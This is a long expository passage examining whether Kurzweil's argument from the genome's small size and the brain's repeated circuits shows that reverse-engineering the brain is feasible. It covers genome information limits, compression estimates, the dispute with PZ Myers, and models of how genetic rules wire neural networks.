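# Whether the brain's repeated circuits and small genome make it feasible to reverse-engineer intelligence

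## The argument from a small genome and repeated circuits

The human brain is a network of about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Neurons produce brief electrical pulses and signal to each other through connections called synapses, where a pulse in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to produce its own. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, so a whole brain has a hundred trillion or more. Much of what a brain can do depends on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

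People inherit a genome, the DNA in their cells, rather than a list of those connections. The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each base pair can take four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The whole genome therefore carries at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes at 8 bits to the byte. That is less than many films take up on a laptop, so most of the detail in an adult brain has to come from somewhere other than the genome.

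The brain's innate design is what biology specifies before experience shapes the brain, such as its regions, its types of neuron and the rules for connecting them. Its learned content is the information that experience stores in it, mostly as changes in synapses, such as a language or how to ride a bicycle.

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued since the early 2000s that the genome is small enough to make it feasible to reverse-engineer the brain, which means studying it to work out its principles of operation well enough to build something that works the same way. Others share this goal. The US National Academy of Engineering made it one of its grand challenges in 2008, as the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski (2010) recalled in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Kurzweil added a reason to think the task is manageable in size.

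### The five steps

Kurzweil made the case in pieces, over many essays and talks. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. The genome is small. Kurzweil rounds it to 800 million bytes, and because much of it is repetition, it compresses to 100 million bytes or fewer.
2. The genome bounds the innate design. The brain's initial design comes from the genome, so it cannot be more complex than the genome is.
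3. Circuits repeat. A small design can produce an enormous brain because the same small circuit recurs a great many times.
4. The remaining detail begins as randomness within constraints, and learning then fills it with meaningful information.
5. The innate design is therefore "a level of complexity we can manage", and people will be able to reverse-engineer the brain.

The phrase in step 5 comes from *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2002 Edge piece in which Kurzweil also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that the brain runs on a few simple ideas.

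Step 1 uses ordinary lossless compression, which stores a repeated passage once and records where the copies go. Kurzweil's standard example is Alu, a stretch of DNA with, by his count, 300,000 copies in the genome. Step 2 has a gap, since a fertilised egg contains more than DNA. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil allowed for this by adding the proteins that control gene activity and the cell's machinery for making proteins, but he judged that they don't change the order of magnitude.

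How can so little information yield so much brain? In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) answered with a picture of the Mandelbrot set. To draw it, take a point *c* on the plane of complex numbers, start with *z* = 0, and keep replacing *z* with *z*² + *c*. If *z* never runs off to infinity, the point belongs to the set and gets coloured black. The resulting image shows new detail at every magnification, and a file of it could fill billions of bytes, yet Kurzweil described its design as "six letters long". In the language of computer science, the image has a small description length, or Kolmogorov complexity: the size of the shortest program that produces it. (Six letters is a little generous, since a program also needs instructions for the repetition and the colouring, but it would still fit on an index card.)

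The comparison with the Mandelbrot set fits how the brain grows better than what the brain contains. A formula fully determines the set, but by Kurzweil's own account, chance during wiring and then years of experience add information to the brain that was not in the genome. He allowed for chance by likening the genome to the description of a "recursive probabilistic fractal".

Kurzweil's worked example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement and holds more than half of the brain's neurons. He put its design at "a few tens of thousands of bytes", though its trillions of tangled connections look vastly complex. In his summary, the genome specifies four types of neuron, one way of arranging them in a module, and an instruction to repeat the module ten billion times with some random variation, within limits, in each copy. The network then fills with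 useful information as a child learns to walk and to catch a fly ball. A year earlier, Kurzweil (2006) had put the same wiring at only "a few thousand bytes". The tenfold difference between the two talks suggests that the figures are rough estimates, not counts of genes. He also cited a computer simulation of the cerebellum that gave results similar to those of human skill-learning tests, but granted that such a match does not prove a model perfect.

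Kurzweil's claim about the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception and reasoning, grew bolder over time. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion in the journal *Partisan Review*, he described the brain as hundreds of regions, each with its own neurons, connections and principles of operation, and with repetition inside each region. By 2010 he was writing of one basic pattern-recognition module that the cortex repeats about a billion times. In the interview that became Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said the module had roughly 100 neurons and 300 million copies, and that the whole neocortex, the part of the cortex that evolved with mammals, ran "the same algorithm". The later version would save an engineer a great deal of work, because one circuit would stand in for many, but it is also easier to refute. By then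 much of the argument depended on repetition. In a video on Big Think, Kurzweil said that 25 million bytes of design could create hundreds of trillions of connections "through redundancy".

Step 4 accounts for the missing information. In *One Half an Argument*, a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge, Kurzweil estimated that the data on connections alone are a million times the information in the genome. The genome constrains how a region's neurons connect, chance determines the wiring within those constraints, and the network then organises itself in response to the world. In his 2005 book he wrote that a newborn's connections are mostly random and only some survive to the age of two. His company's speech-recognition program developed in a similar way. It began with a general method and many adjustable numbers, and became good at its task only after training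 on thousands of hours of recorded speech had corrected those numbers.

Kurzweil also concluded from the randomness that an engineer can ignore most of it. He argued that nobody needs to model every dimple on a neuron's branches, just as a student of computers doesn't need to model every flaw on the surface of a transistor. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because a connection that formed by chance may still matter to what the circuit does. Kurzweil conceded that "certain details are critical" and that somebody has to distinguish them from the noise.

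He had some support for step 5 that does not depend on the genome. He observed that models often become simpler at a higher level. For example, the physics of one transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He expected brain regions to be simpler to describe than the neurons in them. His favourite evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, an auditory researcher whose software modelled about 15 regions of the human hearing system and performed much like human listeners in hearing tests.

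### How the figures moved

The number in step 1 kept changing. In 2001 Kurzweil gave two figures, 23 million bytes in the reply to Lanier and about 100 million in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The best-known version dates from a talk in August 2010, which Ganapati reported for *Wired* in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*.

| Year | Source | Information after compression | Brain's share |
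|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Edge (reply to Lanier) | 23 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2001 | Kurzweil (essay) | about 100 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2002 | Edge | about 23 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2002 | *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* | 12 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2005 | Kurzweil (book) | 30 to 100 million bytes | slightly more than half |
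| 2006 | Kurzweil (talk) | 30 to 100 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2007 | Kurzweil (talk) | 50 to 100 million bytes | no separate figure |
| 2010 | Ganapati | about 50 million bytes | 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code |

The outlier of 12 million is about half of 23 million, so Kurzweil may already have been counting only the brain's share. The rest of the spread comes from how far he thought the genome compresses, which ranged from about 8 to 1 to about 35 to 1. He adjusted his comparison with Microsoft Word to match the estimate, in 2001 calling 23 million bytes less than the program and 100 million bytes about its size. If the genome bounds the design at all, which the next section discusses along with the byte counts, a bound of 100 million bytes supports Kurzweil's argument nearly as well as one of 12 million.

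Converting 25 million bytes into a million lines of code assumes 25 bytes per line. The arithmetic is reasonable, but programmers write code to be read and changed, and compressed DNA need not be easy to read or change. Sejnowski nonetheless told *Wired* that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had objected that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil answered him in a 2012 book, citing the 25 million bytes and 300 million repeated circuits, and the science writer Matt Ridley found the answer "persuasive".

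### The dispute of 2010

The *Wired* report said the brain could be reverse-engineered in perhaps a decade, and based this on the genome arithmetic. The biologist PZ Myers took this for a plan to compute a brain from DNA. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he objected that the genome does not encode the brain's design, which develops through interactions between cells in the embryo. Kurzweil replied that he had not meant this. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the size of the genome does not limit the brain's complexity, that every neuron of the cortex's main type is unique, and that Kurzweil had named no method.

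Kurzweil was right about what he had proposed. In his reply, he called the genome figure an argument about how complex the design is and "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He also corrected the date, since he had given two decades, not one, for understanding the brain's basic principles. His older writings support him. In a 2001 essay, he proposed scanning brains, at first by imaging a frozen one slice by slice and later, from around 2030, with robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries. He used DNA only to gauge how much there was to understand. Still, he had told audiences more than once that the design of the brain "is in the genome", and a biologist could reasonably have read more into that than he intended. Within days, Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) explained that both men agreed nobody can reverse-engineer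 the brain by examining the genome, but disagreed over whether the genome reveals anything about the brain's complexity.

### Three goals under one name

Some of the confusion came from the word "reverse-engineering", which people use for three quite different projects.

Kurzweil said in 2010 that his aim was to understand the brain's principles of operation, and that this did not necessarily require "a grand simulation". Someone who knew the principles could build a machine on them and leave out most of the biology. In his 2005 book, he estimated that simulating what the brain's regions do would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, compared with 10¹⁹ for simulating the fine structure of every neuron.

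A more literal project is to emulate a generic human brain, with the wiring and dynamics of a typical person but nobody's memories, so it would start out knowing nothing. Kurzweil told his 2010 audience that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), also in *Partisan Review*, Kurzweil imagined a scan of his own brain running on a computer in 2035 and behaving as if it were Ray Kurzweil. He pointed out that engineers could make such a copy without understanding how the whole brain thinks. They would need to know how neurons and synapses work locally and have data on the brain down to each connection and the concentrations of signalling chemicals.

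If every step holds, the argument from the genome supports the search for principles. It only partly helps with emulating a generic brain. A short design would specify how to lay out the network, but somebody would still have to simulate the brain's development, or measure what development produces, and then run a hundred trillion connections. The argument doesn't help with copying a person, because a copy needs everything the design leaves out, and by Kurzweil's own estimate the design is a billion times simpler than the mature brain.

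Steps 1 and 2 depend on how much the genome can specify, which is the next topic, and on the way short genetic rules build large networks. Step 3 depends on how much brain circuits repeat. Step 4 raises the question of which wiring is random and whether that matters, and the separate question of what learning adds. Step 5 requires that a short design be easy to find, a premise Kurzweil mostly left unstated. His conclusion itself can be tested against what engineers and neuroscientists had achieved by December 2026 in building systems based on the brain.

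## How much the genome can specify

### The size of a wiring list

The first two steps of Kurzweil's argument depend on how much information the human genome can hold, which is at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds little information because it is nearly the same as the first. In *Hecate*, a paper about a DNA compression program, Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026) put the typical difference between one person's genome and the standard reference genome at about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 percent.

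Would 750 megabytes be enough for a list of every connection in the brain? Each entry in such a list has to name a target neuron. Every bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one neuron out of N takes log₂ N bits, and the size of the whole list in bits is:

neurons × synapses per neuron × log₂(neurons)

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used round numbers for the human brain: 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ synapses per neuron and 37 bits to specify each synapse's target. The product is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Zador calls the resulting limit on inherited wiring the genomic bottleneck.

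The calculation leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would take a few more bits, and assumes fewer synapses than a typical neuron has. It also ignores possible savings. If neurons connected only to others nearby, each entry might need to identify one of just 10,000 neighbours, which takes 13 bits instead of 37. But even a single bit per synapse would come to 10¹⁴ bits, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity, so the genome could not hold a list with an entry for every synapse.

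The physicist Manlio De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, reached a similar answer by estimating how much computer storage the network would need. Storing one bit for every possible pair of neurons, 1 if they are connected and 0 if not, would take 10²² bits. Nearly all of them would be zeros, so programmers usually list only the connections that exist. With a 64-bit label for each neuron, that list would still take 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits.

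A genome can have room to list every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, pointed out that a 302-by-302 table with one bit per cell would record which of its neurons connect to which. That is about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome has around 100 million base pairs and can hold 200 million bits, so the table would fill less than 0.05 percent of it. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, as Zador noted, which is consistent with the idea that their genome determines each connection. But this doesn't show that the genome contains such a list. The worm's neurons have to grow and find each other like those of any other animal, and the same DNA is also needed to build the rest of the worm.

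Even a mouse's genome is far too small to list the connections in its brain. *Constructive connectomics* (Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas, 2022) estimates that a plain record of which neurons connect to which would take at least 10 terabytes for a mouse brain, while the mouse genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. The paper calls these rough estimates, but the list would still not fit in the genome if they were off by a factor of a hundred.

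| Brain | Source of the list estimate | Wiring list (bits) | Genome capacity (bits) | List compared with genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Shuvaev and colleagues | about 90,000 | 200 million | about 1/2,000 |
| Mouse | Kerstjens and colleagues | at least 80 trillion | under 8 billion | over 10,000 times |
| Human cortex only | Shuvaev and colleagues | at least 10¹⁵ | 6 billion | over 160,000 times |
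| Human | Zador | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 billion | about 600,000 times |
| Human, with 64-bit labels | De Domenico | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 billion | about 2 million times |

A genome could hold a list of every connection in a worm's nervous system, but not in a mouse's. A genome the size of the human one, used only to list connections, could cover about 330,000 neurons with a thousand synapses each. That is more than twice as many neurons as a fruit fly has.

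Even a much larger genome couldn't list every connection in the human brain. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, according to Zador, but the list would still be about 15,000 times too long for its genome. A larger genome also doesn't imply a proportionally more complex brain, since nobody thinks the lungfish's brain is 40 times as complex as a person's. Genome size limits how much information a genome can hold, but most of that capacity can go unused.

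The human genome must therefore specify the brain through wiring rules, each of which determines many connections. For example, the simple rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

### The cerebellum's thirty thousand bytes

The same point holds on a smaller scale for the cerebellum, Kurzweil's favourite example. If his "tens of thousands of bytes" means 30,000 bytes, or 240,000 bits, they could specify about 6,500 connections at 37 bits per target, and the cerebellum has trillions. Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry most of its output, each receive about 200,000 synapses by Kurzweil's own account, so those 6,500 connections would be about 3 percent of the inputs to one cell.

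So 30,000 bytes can hold only cell types and rules for connecting them, not learned content such as how to catch a ball. In Kurzweil's account, such skills come from practice. His 2005 book describes a simulation built from such rules by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues at the University of Texas. It had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, which a computer wired at random within set constraints. The researchers therefore didn't have to list the connections, which would have taken about 500,000 bytes, many times Kurzweil's figure for the real cerebellum. After they tuned various settings, the network learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, and its behavior agreed reasonably well with experiments on people and animals.

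Kurzweil (2007) gave no source in the talk for the figure of 30,000 bytes, and Kurzweil (2006) gave none for the smaller figure of "a few thousand bytes". The 2005 book describes the cerebellum's wiring but gives no byte count for it. He may have multiplied a small number of genes by the length of a gene. In the book he assumed about 3,000 useful bases per gene, which is 750 bytes, so a few thousand bytes would be about five genes and 30,000 bytes would be 40.

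Even if the guess is right, the count covers only the wiring and leaves out the information needed to specify the neurons. The book says that most of the genetic information for the brain describes the structure of each type of neuron and how it responds and changes, and that relatively little describes the wiring. The count is a useful illustration of how few bytes a repeated circuit might need, but it isn't a measurement.

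### Compression, function and the brain's share

Kurzweil also says that the genome compresses to 100 million bytes or fewer. In a note in his 2005 book, he supports a range of 30 to 100 million bytes with two calculations.

One approach is to apply ordinary compression to all the DNA. Kurzweil cited 2001 research by Hisahiko Sato and colleagues as evidence that a 90 percent reduction was feasible, which would shrink the genome from 800 million bytes to 80 million.

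The other calculation starts from the genes that code for proteins. He took 26,000 of them, at 3,000 useful bases each, and got 78 million bases or about 20 million bytes. Genes spell out proteins in words of three letters. There are 64 possible words but only 21 meanings, so each word needs 4.4 bits instead of 6, which brings the total to about 15 million bytes. He expected repeated sequences to bring it below 12 million. Then he assumed that the DNA that controls the activity of genes holds about the same amount again, for a total of 24 million. He had reasons to think that this DNA is repetitive, but he gave no measurement to show that the two amounts are equal. (The sum also suggests another explanation for the 12 million bytes that he mentioned in 2002, which may have been the figure for the protein-coding genes alone.)

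Modern compressors fall far short of a 90 percent reduction. Szewczyk and Rahmann tested their program and several rivals on a complete human genome, and the best result was 1.56 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for packing four letters into each byte. For 3.1 billion letters, that is about 600 million bytes, a compression ratio of less than 1.3 to 1. Kurzweil's estimates require at least 8 to 1, and his lower ones require 30 to 1 or more. Szewczyk and Rahmann left GeCo3, a strong but very slow program, out of their charts, so a better result than 1.56 may be possible, though hardly by the factor Kurzweil's estimates require.

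Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring savings against different starting sizes. A text file of DNA uses 8 bits for each letter, and packing each letter into 2 bits saves 75 percent before any real compression. The best program in the test saved about 80 percent of the text file's size, which includes the saving from packing. Kurzweil's 800 million bytes was already the packed size, so that saving can't be applied to it again.

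The genome compresses badly despite its many repeats, mainly because the repeats are no longer exact. Copies of Alu, Kurzweil's standard example, have picked up separate mutations over millions of years, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference. Alu is also only about 300 letters long, so even a million copies make up just a tenth of the genome.

Much smaller files exist. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (2020) describes a method that stores one person's genome in about 3.9 million bytes, and Szewczyk and Rahmann fitted two human genomes into 35.6 million. Both methods record only the differences from a reference genome that the recipient already has. The file sizes therefore reflect how much people's genomes differ, which is much less information than it takes to describe a genome from scratch.

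For Kurzweil's purpose, the right measure is how much of the human genome matters, not how far it can be losslessly compressed. A lossless compressor preserves every letter, but most of them could probably change with no noticeable effect on the person. One way to estimate how much matters is to compare the genomes of different mammals and look for stretches that have changed more slowly than chance would predict, a sign that natural selection has been removing harmful mutations there. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 8 percent of the human genome is under this kind of selection, which comes to about 60 million bytes at 2 bits per letter.

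This estimate is in the middle of Kurzweil's range, so his number was reasonable, though his reason for it was wrong. The estimate could be too high, because many of the letters under selection allow some substitutions and so carry less than 2 bits each. It could also be too low, because comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently.

The brain's share of those 60 million bytes is harder to estimate. Kurzweil put it at half in 2010 and at "perhaps two thirds" in one chapter of the 2005 book, without explaining either figure. Dividing up the genome by organ may not make sense, because the same gene often works in both the brain and the liver, and a neuron needs most of the genes that any other cell needs to stay alive. Counting all of the functional DNA avoids this problem and gives a safe upper limit.

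### Limits from natural selection

The mutation rate provides another estimate of how much of the genome can matter, without comparing species. Copying DNA produces errors, and selection can keep a sequence intact only if it removes harmful errors as fast as new ones arise. In humans, each letter has very roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of changing in a generation. If selection can remove about one harmful mutation per person per generation, it can maintain about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes, and anything beyond that would decay.

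Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published this estimate in 2007 in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He combined it with a speed limit, arguing that selection adds only about one bit of information to a species per generation. (His 25 million bytes covers the whole genome, so its match with Kurzweil's figure for the brain alone is a coincidence.)

Both limits turned out to be too strict, mainly because of sex. Children inherit random mixtures of their parents' genes, so some end up with many harmful mutations and others with few. When those with many leave fewer descendants, selection removes many mutations at once. The physicist David MacKay had already worked this out in a 2003 textbook. In his simple model, the information a sexually reproducing species can gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of letters under selection.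 For 100 million letters, the square root is 10,000, so the gain could be thousands of bits per generation instead of one.

Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik gave a more general treatment in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measured information by how far selection moves a population away from the mix of genes it would have without selection. They proved that the rate of gain can't exceed the size of the population multiplied by the "cost of selection", a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. Since this limit rises with the population, one bit per generation can't be a general law. They also found that the amount of selection needed to keep information depends on how the genome stores it. Holding one particular letter in place takes much more selection than keeping a bit that is spread over many letters with tiny effects, as in a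 trait like height.

The argument from mutation still counts against the idea that all 750 megabytes matter in detail. At the error rate above, a child has about 60 new mutations across the two copies of the genome. If every letter mattered, most of those would do some harm, and it's hard to see how selection could remove them fast enough. But the argument no longer gives a firm number of megabytes, so the estimate of 60 million bytes rests on the comparisons between species.

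### Whether the genome bounds the design

Myers thought that the brain's innate design could hold more information than the genome. He described the genome as a seed of information that starts a process, after which many interactions add more, so nobody can determine a limit on the result by measuring the seed. He compared it to a computer processor. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't set a limit on the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect emulation of the chip wouldn't include the game *Halo: Reach*.

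To judge this objection, it helps to write the bound out. Imagine a computer program that simulates a fertilised human egg as it grows into a newborn baby, and then prints a full description of the baby's brain. The program has to contain the genome. It also needs a decoder, meaning everything else that turns DNA into a body, such as the contents of the egg cell and the laws of physics. Wherever development depends on chance, the program needs a record of how chance fell out, and it needs a record of any signals that came from the mother. The shortest program that produces the brain can't be longer than this one, so:

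description length of a newborn brain ≤ genome + decoder + random events + information from the womb

(Strictly, there is also a small constant for the instructions that hold the parts together.)

Interactions between cells don't appear in the sum, because they add nothing to the length of the program. When two proteins meet in the simulated embryo, the program computes the result from information it already contains. It may have to run for an extremely long time, as a program that draws the Mandelbrot set can, but description length ignores running time. Myers was therefore wrong that interactions inside the embryo add information in the sense relevant to Kurzweil's argument, although the embryo does become more complex in the everyday sense as it grows, and biologists have more to explain.

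The comparison with a processor fails because the game comes from outside, written by programmers and loaded onto the machine. Information from outside adds to the total, but for a brain the equivalent is learned content, which Kurzweil had excluded. In the reply that the neurologist Steven Novella quoted in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, Kurzweil claimed only that the genome constrains the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment.

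Novella objected to that qualification. He argued that a brain does not exist before it interacts with its environment, because its design develops in response to input. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation, binocular vision two working eyes, the motor system work against gravity, and the language areas exposure to language. Novella thought Myers had been too harsh but agreed more with him than with Kurzweil, and concluded that Kurzweil overestimated how tightly the genome constrains the brain.

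Novella was right that nobody can cleanly separate development from experience. But these examples, which are mostly about what happens after birth, show that a newborn's brain is unfinished, not that much information enters the brain before birth. They would matter a great deal to a claim that the genome bounds an adult brain. Kerstjens and colleagues wrote that in vertebrates the fundamental wiring forms before birth, in near isolation from outside information, so the cells of the early embryo must already contain what growing nerve fibres need to find their targets.

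Novella also counted the body as part of the brain's environment. That doesn't raise the bound, because the body grows from the same genome and the simulation already includes it. That leaves the mother's contribution, such as hormones, nutrients and muffled sounds. These can affect a baby's brain, sometimes badly, but they convey little detailed instruction. In his reply to the zoologist Thomas Ray, Kurzweil similarly argued that the level of a hormone in the blood carries very little information because it influences a great many synapses at once.

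Chance could add much more information. De Domenico pointed out that noise in development and in the activity of genes prevents the genome from determining a unique set of connections. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses depended on a single coin toss, recording the tosses would take 10¹⁴ bits, thousands of times more than the genome. The shortest description of a particular newborn's brain, down to its synapses, could therefore be far longer than that of its genome. Myers's claim that the genome doesn't limit the brain's complexity may well be true of an individual brain.

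But building a brain, unlike copying one, doesn't require that record. The program can make its own random choices and grow a different newborn brain on every run, much as the same parents can have children with different brains. Such a program contains the genome, the decoder and little else. Kurzweil's bound applies to the program, not to the individual brains it produces. Myers objected that the differences between neurons matter, and that a brain with identical neurons wouldn't work. The program would produce differences, and a later section covers whether random ones are good enough.

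### The decoder

The decoder is the hardest term to quantify. A message can be short because its recipient already has much of the information, as with the 3.9-million-byte genome files. If an egg cell also held a large store of information, the DNA might only be selecting from that store, and the size of the genome would be a poor guide to the size of the design.

Kurzweil thought his estimate covered this. The blog post *More (morons?) on the Singularity* (2008) quotes him from a *New York Times* discussion, where he put the total at about 50 million bytes "even including the genetic machinery that implements the genome". He referred readers to his book for the analysis, but both calculations in the book's note on compression count only DNA. He may well be right that the machinery adds little, but he needed to show that it does.

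There are decent reasons to expect the decoder to add little that is specific to brains. The mother's cells made the egg's proteins from her own genes, so the genome already describes them. The egg adds information through which molecules it contains, how much of each and where, along with chemical marks on the DNA. The basic machinery for reading genes is also much the same in a mouse, a cow and a human, so it can't account for the differences between their brains. An experiment in 2001 supports this view. A cow gave birth to a gaur, a species of wild ox, after researchers put the nucleus of a gaur cell into a cow's egg. This works only between close relatives, because embryos from more distant species usually die early, so the egg and nucleus must be compatible.

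However, this evidence concerns differences between species. A component that all mammals share could still need a long description, which anyone writing the simulation from scratch would have to provide. Nobody has measured how long a description of a working egg cell would be at the level of detail that development needs.

Physics also determines much of how a brain develops. A gene lists the order of the building blocks in a protein, and the laws of physics then determine how the chain folds. These laws take little space to write down, though simulating their effects takes an enormous amount of computation. Only the first few digits of the constants of nature can matter to any feature that all human brains share. The constants could in principle hold any amount of information in their endless digits, but an embryo develops in warm water, where molecules constantly jostle each other at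 random, so a process that depended on the hundredth digit of some constant would never come out the same way twice.

A weaker version of step 2 still holds. The recipe for a typical newborn brain needs no more than the functional part of the genome, which is probably some tens of megabytes, plus a decoder of unknown size that mostly isn't specific to brains. As Kurzweil said, that is far less information than the wiring of a single adult brain contains, although his figure of 25 million bytes is a guess. But the recipe is written in terms of proteins and cells, and Kurzweil wants principles of operation. In theory, a programmer could type in the genome, run a simulated egg for nine months of simulated time, and produce a working newborn brain without learning how it works.

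## How short genetic rules build large networks

During development, the wiring rules in the genome produce a network step by step. Cells divide and turn into different types, each with its own mix of surface molecules. Growing fibres then follow chemical signals through the tissue and form synapses with the compatible partners they meet.

### From dividing cells to connected neurons

Almost every cell in an embryo has the same genome, but cells differ in which genes they switch on and how strongly. A cell's gene profile is this pattern of activity. When a cell divides, its daughters can have slightly different profiles, and over many divisions these differences add up to distinct cell types. Some active genes produce proteins that stick out of the cell's surface, where they can touch proteins on other cells.

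A young neuron then grows an axon, the fibre that will carry its signals. The axon's tip is a growth cone, a mobile structure that some chemicals attract and others repel. The growth cone can detect a difference of just a few molecules between its two sides. Even so, chemical gradients are too noisy to guide an axon reliably over long distances, so the axon travels in shorter stages. At the end of each stage, the growth cone changes the receptors on its surface and starts to follow a different signal.

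In 1963 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that neurons carry "some kind of individual identification tags" made of chemicals, which would let an arriving axon recognise its partner. Biologists have since found many molecules that could serve as these tags, but removing any one of them usually has only a partial effect, probably because their functions overlap. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, therefore changed several at once in fruit flies.

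A fly smells with about 50 types of receptor neuron, each of which connects to its own type of projection neuron, a cell that passes the signal deeper into the brain. Researchers took the receptor neurons that detect a male pheromone, a scent that normally discourages males from courting other males, and tried to connect them to projection neurons that promote courtship. They considered ten surface proteins. Four of them make cells that carry the same protein stick together. The other six form three pairs, and cells with opposite members of a pair repel each other.

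Changing one protein at a time moved few axons to the new partner. But when the researchers raised the levels of two proteins and lowered those of three others, nearly all the axons switched from their usual partner to the new one. The new synapses worked, too. The courtship neurons began to respond to the male pheromone, and the altered males made courtship displays towards normal males much more often than they received them.

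Five changes in one cell type redirected a whole class of neurons and altered the animal's behaviour. The team then used the same approach to connect a second type of receptor neuron to several different partners. This doesn't mean that five proteins could wire a fly's entire sense of smell, because the axons already grew to the right part of the brain, and each one searches for a partner along a narrow path where it has to distinguish between only a few candidates. A short code can be enough partly because earlier steps narrow the options and later ones can reuse a small set of labels.

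### Wiring as a table of gene interactions

In 2020 Dániel Barabási and Albert-László Barabási turned this kind of matching into a formula, the genetic connectome model. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, later used it to build artificial networks that perform tasks. The model needs two tables. The profile table, X, has a row for each neuron and a column for each gene, with a 1 wherever the neuron uses the gene. The interaction table, O, has a row and a column for each gene, and records which pairs of genes produce a connection when one is active in the sending neuron and the other in the receiving neuron. The wiring, W, follows from them:

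W = H(X O Xᵀ)

Whether neuron *i* connects to neuron *j* depends on the sum of the interaction table's entries for every pairing of a gene active in *i* with a gene active in *j*. Xᵀ is the profile table with its rows and columns swapped, which lets the multiplication compute this sum. The function H turns a positive sum into a 1, for a connection, and any other sum into a 0.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 use gene A, neurons 3 and 4 use gene B, and the interaction table has a 1 for "A to B" and zeros elsewhere. Neurons 1 and 2 then each connect to both 3 and 4, so the single 1 produces four connections. If a thousand neurons used A and another thousand used B, the same entry would produce a million. A negative entry could represent repulsion, like that between the paired proteins in the fly.

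With N neurons and G genes, the two tables have N × G + G × G entries between them, while the wiring has N × N:

| Neurons | Genes | Entries in the two tables | Possible connections | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,100 | 1 million | 99 times |
| 1 million | 10 | 10,000,100 | 1 trillion | about 100,000 times |

Short rules limit how much neurons' connections can differ. Ten genes that are either on or off allow only 1,024 different profiles. In the network of a million neurons, about a thousand neurons would share each profile and make exactly the same connections.

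Nearly all the entries are in the profile table. The interaction table stays at 100 entries however large the network becomes, but the profile table gains a row with every neuron. Giving each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain its own profile would take at least 37 genes and about 3.2 trillion entries. That is more than 500 times what the genome can hold, so it can't store a profile for each neuron, just as it can't store a list of connections. The genetic connectome model covers a late stage of development, when neurons already have their identities and their axons have reached the right area, so it doesn't explain how the profiles arise.

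It also leaves out what happens after the first connections form. In the pathway from the eye to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, chemical gradients lay out a map of the retina, and spontaneous bursts of activity refine it before the animal opens its eyes. Barabási and colleagues argue that this activity may only guide the process, since neurons in ferrets still became sensitive to the orientation of lines when experimenters silenced the bursts.

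### Where the gene profiles come from

Cells could get their profiles from the history of their divisions. Kerstjens and colleagues developed this idea into a model of how axons find their way, which they call familial guidance. It assumes that each daughter cell has its mother's profile plus a change:

daughter's profile = mother's profile + δ

A neuron's profile is the sum of the changes along its line of descent, and it can serve as a kind of postal address. Changes from early divisions are like the country, because a large part of the brain shares them, and changes from recent divisions are like the street. Daughter cells usually stay near each other, so cells with similar addresses end up close together. Thirty-seven rounds of doubling can turn one cell into more than 100 billion. The genome doesn't have to store their addresses, because the same system of gene control operates in every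 cell and the next change depends on the cell's current state.

If this is right, patterns of gene activity should divide the brain into regions nested inside larger regions. To check, the researchers used the Allen Institute's atlas of the developing mouse brain, which records the activity of about 2,000 genes in small cubes of tissue. They split the cubes into two groups by the main difference in their gene activity, then split each group again, and so on, without using the cubes' locations. When they mapped the groups back onto the brain, the groups formed continuous, nested regions. The pattern was fairly stable from the middle of pregnancy to adulthood, and it vanished when they shuffled the data. Even 20 genes picked at random gave groupings that agreed with those from the full set well above chance, so the address doesn't seem to depend on a few special genes.

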